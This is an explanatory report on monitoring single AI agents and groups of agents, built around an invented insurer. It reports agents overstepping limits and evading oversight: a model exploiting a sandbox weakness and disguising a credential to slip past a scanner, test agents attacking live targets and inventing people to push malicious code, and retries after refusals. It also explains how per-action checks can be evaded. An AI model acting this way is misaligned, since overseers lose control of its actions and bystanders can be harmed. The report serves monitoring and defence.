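# Monitoring AI agents singly and in groups, and deciding how much autonomy to give them

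## Agents, groups of agents and autonomy: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) together with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and read documents, and an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone looks at its work. When a company uses several agents, one agent's output may become another's input, and two agents that never exchange a message may still edit the same file. So people have to notice when an agent or a group of agents goes wrong, and decide how much the agents may do without asking.

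An invented insurer, with invented numbers, is the example for both problems. It runs three agents. The intake agent reads whatever a claimant sends in and turns it into a record, the assessment agent compares that record with the policy and recommends a decision, and the payment agent pays. Together they handle 1,000 claims a day at about 20 actions a claim, or roughly 20,000 actions a day.

### How an agent works

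In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a long study of agents for the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats the loop as what makes a system an agent. Suppose a claim for a burst pipe reaches the insurer's assessment agent. The model first plans to find the policy and check whether it covers water damage. It then outputs a request to search the policy database, and the surrounding software runs the search and returns the policy's text. The policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones, so the model revises its plan and asks for the plumber's report. Nobody wrote those steps down beforehand, whereas in an ordinary automated workflow a programmer fixes the order of the steps, even if a language model carries out some of them.

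(Words such as "plan" and "decide" are shorthand here. They mean that the system produces output which we would call planning or deciding if a person had produced it.)

The model only produces output. Reid and colleagues use the term *harness* for the software that keeps the loop going by turning the model's output into actions and feeding the results back in. The harness can also impose approval points, where it holds a proposed action until a person accepts it. Further software, the *scaffold*, supplies particular tools, memory and connections to other services. The location of an approval point matters because a harness set to hold every payment above $5,000 will do so whatever the model outputs, while a line in the model's instructions telling it to ask first works only as long as the model follows it.

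An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The insurer is the principal of all three of its agents. A *run* is everything one agent does on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. The *trace* is the stored record of a run: the inputs, the model's reasoning where available, the tool calls, the messages and the results. A *handoff* occurs when one agent passes a task or a result to another.

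### Capability, permission and autonomy

People often confuse an agent's capability, permission and autonomy. Its capability is what it is able to do. Its permission covers the tools, files, accounts and systems it can access. Its autonomy is how far it may decide and act without a person's involvement. The insurer's assessment agent might be capable of paying claims but have no access to the bank account. The payment agent has that access, but the insurer may still require a clerk to release each payment.

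Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for permission and autonomy. *Agent approvals & security* describes a "sandbox mode", which limits where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, and an "approval policy", which determines when it must stop and ask. A user can combine them freely. For example, Codex can be allowed to work without ever asking for approval but only to read files. In the usual preset, it edits files and runs commands inside one working folder and asks before doing anything beyond that. A user can also turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts, which OpenAI advises against.

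One available combination, in which Codex sends its approval requests to a second agent instead of the user, is harder to classify. The sandbox is unchanged, so Codex has the same permissions, and its requests are still reviewed. But a person is no longer involved in the decision, so Codex is more autonomous by the definition above. An organisation that counts "reviewed" actions should therefore ask whether a person or an agent reviewed them.

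An agent also need not have the same autonomy in everything it does. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's practice of letting everyday low-risk actions proceed without interruption and stopping higher-risk ones for review. For the insurer, the natural unit for setting autonomy is the *function*, one separable piece of work such as reading a claim, recommending a decision or paying money. The claims system could safely read documents alone but not pay out alone, so it makes little sense to set one level of autonomy for the whole system. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and several published scales number them.

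How much autonomy people give agents seems to depend on more than the models' capability. The best available data come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its researchers measured how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Most stretches of work were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, whereas capability alone should have produced jumps. Users' experience with the product also mattered. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%.

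Anthropic's data support the claim that people change how much autonomy they grant for reasons other than the model's ability. They do not establish Anthropic's stronger conclusion, that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The length of a stretch of work depends on the difficulty of the task, the speed of the model and the mix of users, all of which were changing at once. Anthropic also compares its figures with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though it warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a human would need, in a setting without real consequences, and it marks the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. An insurer would be unlikely to let an agent pay claims unattended at that success rate.

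An agent may also be able to do a task without doing it dependably. Reid and colleagues note that agents do best in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors show up quickly, and struggle in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the result. Assessing a claim looks more like legal work in this respect. Faulty code often fails when someone runs it, but a wrongly refused claim may go unnoticed until the customer complains.

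### When agents affect one another

A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. The agents can have the same design. If the insurer starts ten copies of its assessment agent to clear a backlog, each copy counts as a separate agent because it has its own task and information.

One agent can affect another by sending it a direct message, such as the record that the intake agent sends to the assessment agent. Agents can also affect each other less obviously through a *shared environment*, which consists of the files, code repositories, calendars, memory or services that several agents use. One agent changes something there, and another comes across the change later, without any message between them.

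Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 one agent, running OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, a version of Claude, to look the list up, and that agent created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The false belief started with a message but then spread through the file, so anyone who monitored only the messages would have missed how it continued to spread.

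Suppose the insurer tests each of its three agents thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. It still does not know whether they are safe together. For example, a customer might have a repair bill of $2,000 and an excess of $500 (the part of the loss that the customer bears). The intake agent subtracts the excess, as its designers intended, and records a claim of $1,500. The assessment agent's designers expected it to receive the full bill, so it subtracts the excess again and recommends $1,000. The payment agent pays the recommended amount, which is $500 too little, even though each agent passed its own tests.

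This is an *interaction failure*, which arises from what passes between agents and may be invisible in any one agent's record. Interaction failures include misread handoffs, errors that a whole group comes to share, and coordination that nobody authorised. In an earlier Gradient Institute study, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Each agent has only part of the information, and the number of possible outcomes grows quickly as agents are added. Agents also adapt to one another's behaviour, so their patterns of behaviour may change from one day to the next.

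Several agents can sometimes correct an individual's error, for instance by voting, so groups are not always worse than single agents. Testing agents one by one is still useful, because every group inherits the weaknesses of its members. But these tests can't fully show how the agents will behave as a group. That requires testing them together, in the arrangement in which they will run and for long enough for problems between them to develop.

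### Who governs the whole

The insurer can run such a test because it owns all three agents, but many organisations will not be in that position. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. What an organisation can observe differs sharply across the three situations.

In the first, *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the government's own summary of the study, explains that such an organisation can specify, inspect, monitor and intervene on every agent as it sees fit. The insurer can read each trace, watch the shared claims files and stop any of the three agents. It may still struggle to understand what they do, because the reasons for one decision may be scattered across three agents' records,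 and 20,000 actions a day is a lot for anyone to read. But the insurer misses something only if it did not record it or did not look.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. For example, the insurer might join a platform where repair firms' agents submit quotes. It can fully observe its own agents and see the quotes it receives, but it cannot inspect the repair firms' agents, their instructions or their internal records. It also cannot reliably detect patterns that span the platform. If the repair firms' agents began to raise their prices in step across many insurers, each participant would have only part of the evidence. To detect the pattern, the members would need to build something together, such as a shared log, common identities for agents or monitoring of the whole platform, so what an organisation can observe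 depends largely on what it negotiated before it joined.

The third situation is the *open environment*, where no one governs the whole. For example, a stranger's agent might file a claim through the insurer's public website. The insurer can record little beyond what arrives and what its own agents do in response. It may not know whose agent it is dealing with, what that agent's instructions are or even whether the other party is an AI agent. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A record of good behaviour is of limited help, because it takes many interactions to build up and a hostile party can fake it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. An organisation can restrict its own agents to narrow tasks or deal only with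 agents that follow the same voluntary standards, though the infrastructure for checking that they do is still largely immature.

The boundaries between these situations are easier to cross than they look. When a customer uses a personal agent to write and submit a claim, the insurer's claims system includes an agent that the insurer does not govern, even if the insurer still thinks of the system as entirely its own. There can also be boundaries within a company. Reid and colleagues allow that a division or even a team may count as a separate governing unit, in which case two departments with their own agents would also need shared rules.

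### Deployment in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues learned about current practice by consulting people from a selection of online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and start-ups that supply agents. They thank ten people by name for consultation on industry practice. Because they did not survey companies, their study can't be used to estimate how common systems like the insurer's are, or what share of companies follow any other practice.

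Companies mostly used agents in two ways. They used them internally to help staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person could review the output or a program could test it. They also used them to serve customers, but with strict limits and narrow tasks, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering queries from a fixed set of procedures.

Deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Firms had several agents but were not building systems that explicitly connected them, and the researchers had yet to see an organisation link agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Coding tools were an exception, since a main agent may start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also passed a query from one agent to a specialist. This was usually a single handoff that included the full original context, and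 often only one agent was active at a time, so there was little room for misunderstanding.

The insurer's chain of three agents, which ends in a payment, is therefore more advanced than what these consultations found. It is still plausible, since the study lists Allianz's Nemo, a system of agents that assesses, verifies and resolves simple insurance claims within set procedures.

Interaction between agents needs to be addressed before companies start to design for it. The consultations also found that agents working for different people in the same organisation may already interact through documents, calendars and code. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expects that agents within one organisation will almost certainly interact, whether on instruction or by accident. On the present evidence, accidental interaction deserves at least as much attention as planned interaction.

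Anthropic, a model supplier, examined a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through its public service. Software engineering accounted for almost half. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures cover one supplier in late 2025 and early 2026, and rely on classifications by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Because they count calls rather than deployments, agents that make many small edits weigh heavily. Anthropic also could not reliably link the calls in a run, so it could judge individual actions but not their combined effect.

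## What has to be recorded: identities, actions, messages and shared files

Anthropic could not reliably link the tool calls in a run, and the insurer would have the same difficulty if it stored 20,000 actions a day with nothing to connect them. The insurer has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong, because if nobody noted which version of a file an agent read, it may be impossible to find out later.

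*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early treatment of the problem, proposed identifiers, which show others that they are dealing with an agent and perhaps which one; real-time monitoring, which flags or blocks problems as they occur; and activity logs, which preserve inputs and outputs for later. Real-time monitoring doesn't require storage, so a messaging app can automatically delete an abusive message without keeping the conversation. But it only catches problems that someone can recognise at the time. If the insurer's agents slightly underpay one kind of claim, every payment looks normal, and the pattern may emerge only after months, when the insurer will need logs of the earlier payments.

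### Who acted

If ten copies of the assessment agent are running, a record that "the assessment agent" refused a claim doesn't show which copy refused it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving each running instance, rather than each model or type of agent, a persistent identifier linked to a named person who is accountable for the agent's configuration and behaviour. The insurer might call one copy Assessment 7 and keep a register of its owner, model, instruction version and, if another agent started it, that agent's identifier.

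This link to a person can be lost in ordinary ways. Several agents may share one service account (a login that belongs to software rather than to a person), so the bank sees only that "the claims system" made a payment. An agent may serve many employees without recording whose task it is doing. Or it may use an employee's login, so that its actions look like the employee's own. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to enter agents in their existing access-management systems as actors in their own right. They consider the technology for this mature, so if an insurer can't name an agent's owner, the cause is probably neglect rather than an unsolved problem.

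Methods for identifying agents across organisations are much less developed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Seven published stable identifying details and network addresses that a website could check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

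Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. Each request carried a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiving website could check it against a published key. If a customer used ChatGPT Agent to file a claim, the insurer could confirm that the request came from that product, but the signature alone would not establish who the customer was or what they had asked for. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure.

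### What each record contains

A record of a tool call needs to include the permission the agent relied on, as well as the action and its result. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend $20,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. During the negotiation, its principal lowers the limit to $10,000, and the agent closes a deal above the new limit. A record of the purchase alone would not show the error. An investigator also needs the limit the agent used, the time it checked, and the limit in force when it bought. Refused and failed calls are also worth recording, since repeated attempts to open a forbidden file matter even if none succeeds.

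The record of a handoff should contain the sender, the receiver, the task and the content. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging what the receiving agent inferred from the content. When the insurer's agents subtracted the excess twice, both handled the same figure of $1,500. The mistake lay in what each took the figure to mean, so a log of the figure alone would not reveal it. However, an agent's stated interpretation is also model output, and may not match the interpretation it acts on.

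Each change to a shared file or an agent's memory needs a record of who made it, when, and on what evidence. In the AI Village case, that record would have distinguished the empty file that Claude created from a real export of a contact list. Recording who reads a file is just as important, because a change affects another agent only if that agent comes across it. Memory can also outlast the agent that wrote it. Chan and colleagues point out that investigators may have to combine the logs of two agents if one is in effect a continuation of the other.

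People approve and correct agents' actions, stop agents, and change their permissions. The record of each decision should name the person who made it and show what they had on screen at the time. If a second agent gave the approval, as Codex allows, the record should name that agent instead.

The Australian Government covers much of this in an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI. Agencies must continuously monitor individual agents, their interaction with their environment and the system as a whole. The addendum then lists what this "may include", so the individual items are suggestions. Among them are:

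- the sequence of agents' actions and their interactions with one another
- interactions between agents, tools, memory and the environment
- whether each agent stays within its permitted scope
- error messages from failed tool calls
- duplicated, stale, leaked or poisoned memory, and unauthorised access to it
- changes in constraints and authorisations.

Agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central layer for overseeing all their agents, which may include audit trails. The monitoring list is useful for checking whether an organisation has forgotten the environment. It leaves out the approvals and corrections that people make, so an agency using it as a checklist for its records would have to add them.

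### Following one claim

Suppose another customer has a repair bill of $2,000, made up of $1,100 for a plumber and $900 for drying out a room. The excess is again $500, so the insurer owes $1,500, but it pays $1,000. That is exactly what the customer would have received if the agents had subtracted the excess twice. The insurer has these records, in order of time:

| No. | Who acted | Action | Permission | Based on | Result |
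|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assessment 2 | Edits the shared price guide | May edit guide | One quote from a different claim | Guide version 12: limit for drying a room falls from $900 to $400 |
| 2 | Intake 4 | Hands claim to Assessment 7 | May read and forward claims | Customer's documents | Bill of $2,000, marked "before excess" |
| 3 | Assessment 7 | Reads the price guide | May read guide | Guide version 12 | Limit of $400 for drying |
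| 4 | Assessment 7 | Hands recommendation to Payment 1 | May recommend | Records 2 and 3 | $1,100 + $400 − $500 = $1,000 |
| 5 | Clerk | Approves payment | May approve up to $5,000 | Record 4 | Approved without change |
| 6 | Payment 1 | Pays customer | May pay approved sums | Records 4 and 5 | $1,000 paid |

An investigator starts with the payment and works backwards. Payment 1 paid the amount that Assessment 7 had recommended and the clerk had approved. Assessment 7 subtracted the excess only once, from a bill correctly marked "before excess", which rules out the earlier explanation. The missing $500 comes from the limit on drying costs. Assessment 7 found that limit in version 12 of the guide, which Assessment 2 had created on the basis of a single quote. The clerk saw only the recommendation, so had no particular reason to question the limit.

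With the "based on" column, the table can be drawn as a graph. Each record is a point, and an arrow runs from an earlier record to a later one whenever the later one used something the earlier one produced. Here the arrows run from 1 to 3, from 2 and 3 to 4, from 4 to 5, and from 4 and 5 to 6. Replacing each record with whoever acted gives a graph of who influenced whom, called an *interaction graph*. Reid and colleagues recommend building one so that the people in charge can see how information moves between agents.

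In this graph Assessment 2 influenced Assessment 7, although the two never exchanged a message and Assessment 2 never worked on the claim. Assessment 2's log contains an edit to the guide but not who read the guide afterwards, and Assessment 7's log contains a limit of $400 but not who set it. Someone can connect the two logs only if both identify the same version of the same file. Having the file store record every read and write is safer, because that also captures changes by people and by programs that keep no agent log.

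Without the "based on" column, the insurer can still establish who paid, how much, with what permission and who approved it, but not where the $400 limit came from. Record 1 mentions the same figure, but the match would prove little if several copies of the assessment agent had edited the guide that morning. The insurer also could not trace every other claim that relied on version 12, and at 1,000 claims a day there might be many underpaid customers.

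The harness can record which text it gave to the model, but not whether that text changed the model's output, so even in a complete graph an arrow means only that one event could have influenced another. In this example the arithmetic in record 4 settles whether it did, but a refusal based on forty pages of documents would leave far more doubt.

### Common formats and what suppliers disclose

The insurer's three agents may come from different suppliers, and their records are easier to join if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the data that programs emit about how they run, proposes such names in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A "span" is a record of one operation, such as starting an agent or using a tool. The conventions include fields for an agent's identifier, name and version,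 and for the conversation an operation belongs to.

A system can follow these conventions and still produce records that lack the detail needed for the claim above. The agent's instructions and the messages it receives are "opt-in" fields, so someone has to choose to collect them. Before the conventions moved to their own repository, the fields for creating an agent also didn't include one for the person responsible for it, so the insurer would have had to add one.

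The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reported in May that they were still in development, with no public timeline for a stable version. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. One revision renamed the field for the model's provider, and OpenTelemetry advises existing tools not to switch to newer conventions by default. Two of the insurer's agents could therefore use different names for that field, and a search for one name would miss the other agent's records. Adopting the conventions still seems better than inventing a private format, provided the insurer records which version each agent uses.

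A buyer may not know in advance what an agent will record. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied provided detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, while six showed only summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, public information didn't show whether a customer could monitor individual runs. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers relied on public information and did not test the agents, so some products may record more than these figures suggest. An insurer should ask to see a sample trace before it buys.

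### Tampering, personal data and cost

A log is poor evidence if the agents it covers can change it. The Australian Government's example of a restriction worth monitoring is that an agent must not delete emails, audit logs or datasets. The July 2026 incident described under "Coordination that nobody authorised" involved altered transcripts. The harness, the tools and the file store should therefore write the records, and the agents should have no permission to edit them.

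An organisation can also make tampering detectable by including in each new record a short fingerprint computed from the previous record. Anyone who alters record 3 changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in record 4. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the insurer should regularly store a copy of the latest one where that person can't reach it. Fingerprints can't reveal that a record was already false when the software wrote it.

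Good traces also collect personal data. The insurer's would contain bank details, medical reports and photographs of people's homes. Chan and colleagues note that data protection law may treat agents' logs as personal data, and that records of agents acting for people in many areas of life are also records of those people. They recommend giving each reader only the records and detail the task requires. The insurer's managers might see only totals, while an investigator could open one customer's trace after giving a reason. Reid and colleagues describe a technique that could keep some of the data out of the traces. The agents work with placeholders such as "customer ID", and separate software inserts the real values only when it sends the result.

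More detail also costs more to store and analyse. The insurer's 20,000 actions a day come to 7.3 million a year. Storing the model's full input at every step, rather than only the new part, would multiply the volume, because the input commonly repeats the earlier steps of the run. A run of 20 equally long steps would then take up as much storage as 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps instead of 20.

Chan and colleagues suggest that logs might cover only actions above some threshold of significance. That would save space, but it is risky when agents share files. The edit in record 1 probably looked trivial when Assessment 2 made it, but without a record of it nobody could explain the underpayment. It seems better to keep a short record of every action, with its actor, permission, sources and result. The insurer could keep these short records for years and save space by deleting most documents and messages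 from the traces earlier. Slow-moving harms require long retention, which conflicts with privacy. Deleting the full text earlier would ease that conflict, although even a short record can identify a customer.

### Agents run by another organisation

All of this assumes that the insurer controls the software around its agents. When a repair firm's agent submits a quote, the graph stops at the boundary between the two companies, because only the repair firm would have a record of what the quote was based on.

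Organisations that share a platform can extend the graph with a shared log and common identities. Reid and colleagues add that the log should make tampering evident and that each participant should sign its own agents' records. The repair firm's signature would prevent it from later substituting a different record undetected, which is useful in a dispute, but would not prove that its agent did what the record describes.

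The insurer has no such agreement to rely on when an unknown agent uses the public website. Chan and colleagues' proposals depend mainly on the companies that run agents as a service, because those companies already see the inputs and outputs. A person who downloads a model and runs it on a home computer bypasses those companies.

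## Monitoring a single agent: separate actions and whole runs

The insurer's records help to prevent harm only if something checks them while the agents are still working. A program that does this is called a *monitor*. It receives part or all of an agent's trace and either lets the run continue or raises an alert, and some monitors can also stop the agent. In a single agent there are five main signs to look for:

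- The agent acts outside its task or permissions. The assessment agent has no reason to open payroll files, even if its login happens to allow it.
- It drifts from its instructions. Told to check the photographs before recommending any large payment, it does so for the first hour and then stops.
- It tries again after a refusal, perhaps with a slightly different request.
- It uses an unusual amount of time, money, data or network traffic.
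- It reports work that it did not do, such as reading a plumber's report that it never opened.

None of these proves that anything is wrong, since an agent may repeat a search only because the database was briefly down. But they do occur in current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, a second model had refused the agent's request and told it not to try anything similar. Sol tried anyway in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In the other test, the obstacle was a warning or error message from the environment. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An agent that respects an explicit refusal may still try to get around an "access denied" message. Both tests ran without the finished product's safeguards, and the second mostly involved low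 stakes, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

### Three kinds of check

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule that checks one proposed action against the agent's permissions, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. For example, the insurer's harness might block any payment to a bank account that isn't in the customer's file. Such a rule takes little compute, is predictable and can stop a payment before the money leaves. But it misses whatever its writer didn't foresee, and it can't check whether a payment to the right account is for the right amount.

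Statistical comparison can flag failures that nobody described in advance. The insurer measures ordinary runs (how long they take, how many files they open, how much data they send), and a program scores how far each new run lies from them. If assessment runs average 8 actions with a standard deviation of 2, a run of 30 actions is 11 standard deviations above the average. The score shows only that the run is unusual, and after a flood many legitimate runs would be unusual too. The method also misses any failure already present when the insurer took its measurements. If the agents had been subtracting the excess twice since the first day, the underpaid claims would look typical.

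The third option is to have another language model review the agent's work. The reviewing model reads the agent's instructions, some or all of the trace and a description of what counts as misbehaviour, then outputs a label, often with a severity rating and a short explanation. It can catch misbehaviour that is hard to define in a rule, such as an agent interpreting its instructions far too generously. But it misses what the trace doesn't contain, can be misled by a plausible explanation and may share the agent's blind spots. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a reviewing model to find cheating in its tests of AI systems, labelling both whole runs and single actions. AISI revised the reviewer several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

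### When each step looks acceptable

All three checks can work on one action at a time or on a whole run, and the choice matters most for agents that work for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that staff had begun to use, built to work alone for very long periods. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

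In one case, OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only in the company's chat, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post them in a public code repository. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results.

In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It wrote both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

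The scanner failed because it checked each action for a forbidden item, and after the disguise no single action contained one. Asking a person to approve each action would have had much the same weakness, since a person has little reason to refuse one ordinary-looking line of code. The purpose becomes clear only when someone reads the blocked attempt, the change and the final use together. The insurer's rule of holding every payment above $5,000 could fail in the same way. If the payment agent settled a $9,000 claim in two payments of $4,500, both would pass.

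OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. When the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue. Pausing suits a monitor that is often wrong, because a false alarm then delays the work without losing any of it. Pausing is less useful once the harm is done, so the insurer would want the whole-run check to finish before the payment agent pays.

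OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It did not publish the detection rate, the number of cases or the false-alarm rate, and the model did not always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replay. The severity ratings are also debatable, since one of the misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and only a timeout kept it from doing damage.

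This is a company's account of its own model. The scanner case is enough to support monitoring whole runs, even without statistics, but the replay is weak evidence of how well such monitoring works.

A monitor also has to be running to catch misbehaviour. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news article about the company's monitoring, reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face (discussed in "Coordination that nobody authorised") began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors.

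### Unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

OpenAI didn't say how often its long-running model misbehaved. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, gives figures for one set of tests. AISI gave agents built on seven models a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs. In 10 runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

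The rate differed greatly between models. Agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the remaining 44, which used five other models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

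AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online, and AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The 8% was measured only in these tests, and the insurer can't apply it to claims.

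The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and staff ended every run within an hour. Unusual network traffic, one of the simplest warning signs, was enough to expose an elaborate deception without relying on the agent's own account of its work. But the alert came up to three days late. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened, and it accepts that such a monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

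### How many alerts are true

Suppose that 2 of the insurer's 20,000 daily actions are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it correctly flags 1.8 actions and wrongly flags about 200 of the other 19,998. The insurer gets about 202 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% of them are for harmful actions.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are true is

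r × d ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of cases that are harmful, d is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. When r is tiny, f determines almost everything. For half of the insurer's alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

Now suppose the monitor reviews whole runs instead. For simplicity, we treat all the work on one claim as a single run, which gives 1,000 runs a day, and assume the two harmful actions fall in different runs. With the same error rates, the monitor again catches 1.8 of the 2 harmful runs, but it wrongly flags only 1% of the 998 harmless runs, or about 10. That makes about 12 alerts a day, of which 15% are true.

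| What the monitor reviews | Cases a day | Harmful | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 20,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| Whole runs | 1,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

This improvement assumes that the error rates stay the same, and they may not. If the monitor checked each of a run's 20 actions separately, with independent errors, and flagged the run whenever any action looked bad, it would wrongly flag 18% of harmless runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). That would produce about 180 false alerts a day and eliminate almost all of the advantage. A whole-run monitor is worth having only if it uses the surrounding actions to explain away things that look suspicious in isolation. It might also catch less than 90%, because one bad step is easy to overlook in a long trace.

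Good test results can also mislead because serious misbehaviour is probably much rarer in ordinary work than in tests. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of AISI's runs. If 8% of the insurer's runs were harmful, instead of 0.2%, nearly 90% of the same monitor's alerts would be true. When OpenAI had models redo the last part of 54,218 real internal coding tasks in simulation, its monitor raised serious flags on 0.063% of them for Astra and 0.135% for Sol. These flags are not confirmed cases, but they suggest that 0.2% is not unrealistically low. A supplier that advertises what share of its monitor's alerts are true should also state how common misbehaviour was in the test.

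One remedy is to have a second monitor review the 202 action-level alerts. If it had the same error rates as the first monitor and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would pass on about 1.6 true alerts and 2 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alerts would be true, but the two monitors together would catch only 81% of harmful actions. In practice, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

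Diario TI describes OpenAI's current system as a series of stages. Classifiers that need little compute first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and are set to flag too much rather than miss something. A reviewing model then examines recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can then read the entire history. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the trace with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the internet from an environment without authorised access. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face attack and reported an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their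 sandbox, but nobody outside the company has published a validation of that replay.

OpenAI's system also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the first stage did not flag. This is necessary because a monitor's alerts don't show what it misses, but sampling finds those misses slowly. The insurer's whole-run monitor misses 0.2 harmful runs a day, so even a perfect review of 5% of the unflagged runs would find one about every 100 days. Planting known bad cases reveals misses sooner, but only for failures that someone has already thought of. "How much human reviewers can check" covers how many people are needed to handle the alerts.

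### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it may find the intention behind an action that looks innocent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that such monitoring is a promising opportunity for oversight, but an imperfect and possibly fragile one.

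Good evidence supports monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's long-running model wrote down exactly why it was disguising the credential. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors reading the reasoning were highly reliable at catching leading models cheating on coding tasks. In other experiments, however, models used hints or biases in the question without mentioning them in their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that those tasks were so easy that the models did not need to reason in writing, and the text was a justification added afterwards. They argued that a monitor can rely on the reasoning when the model can't complete the task without writing it out.

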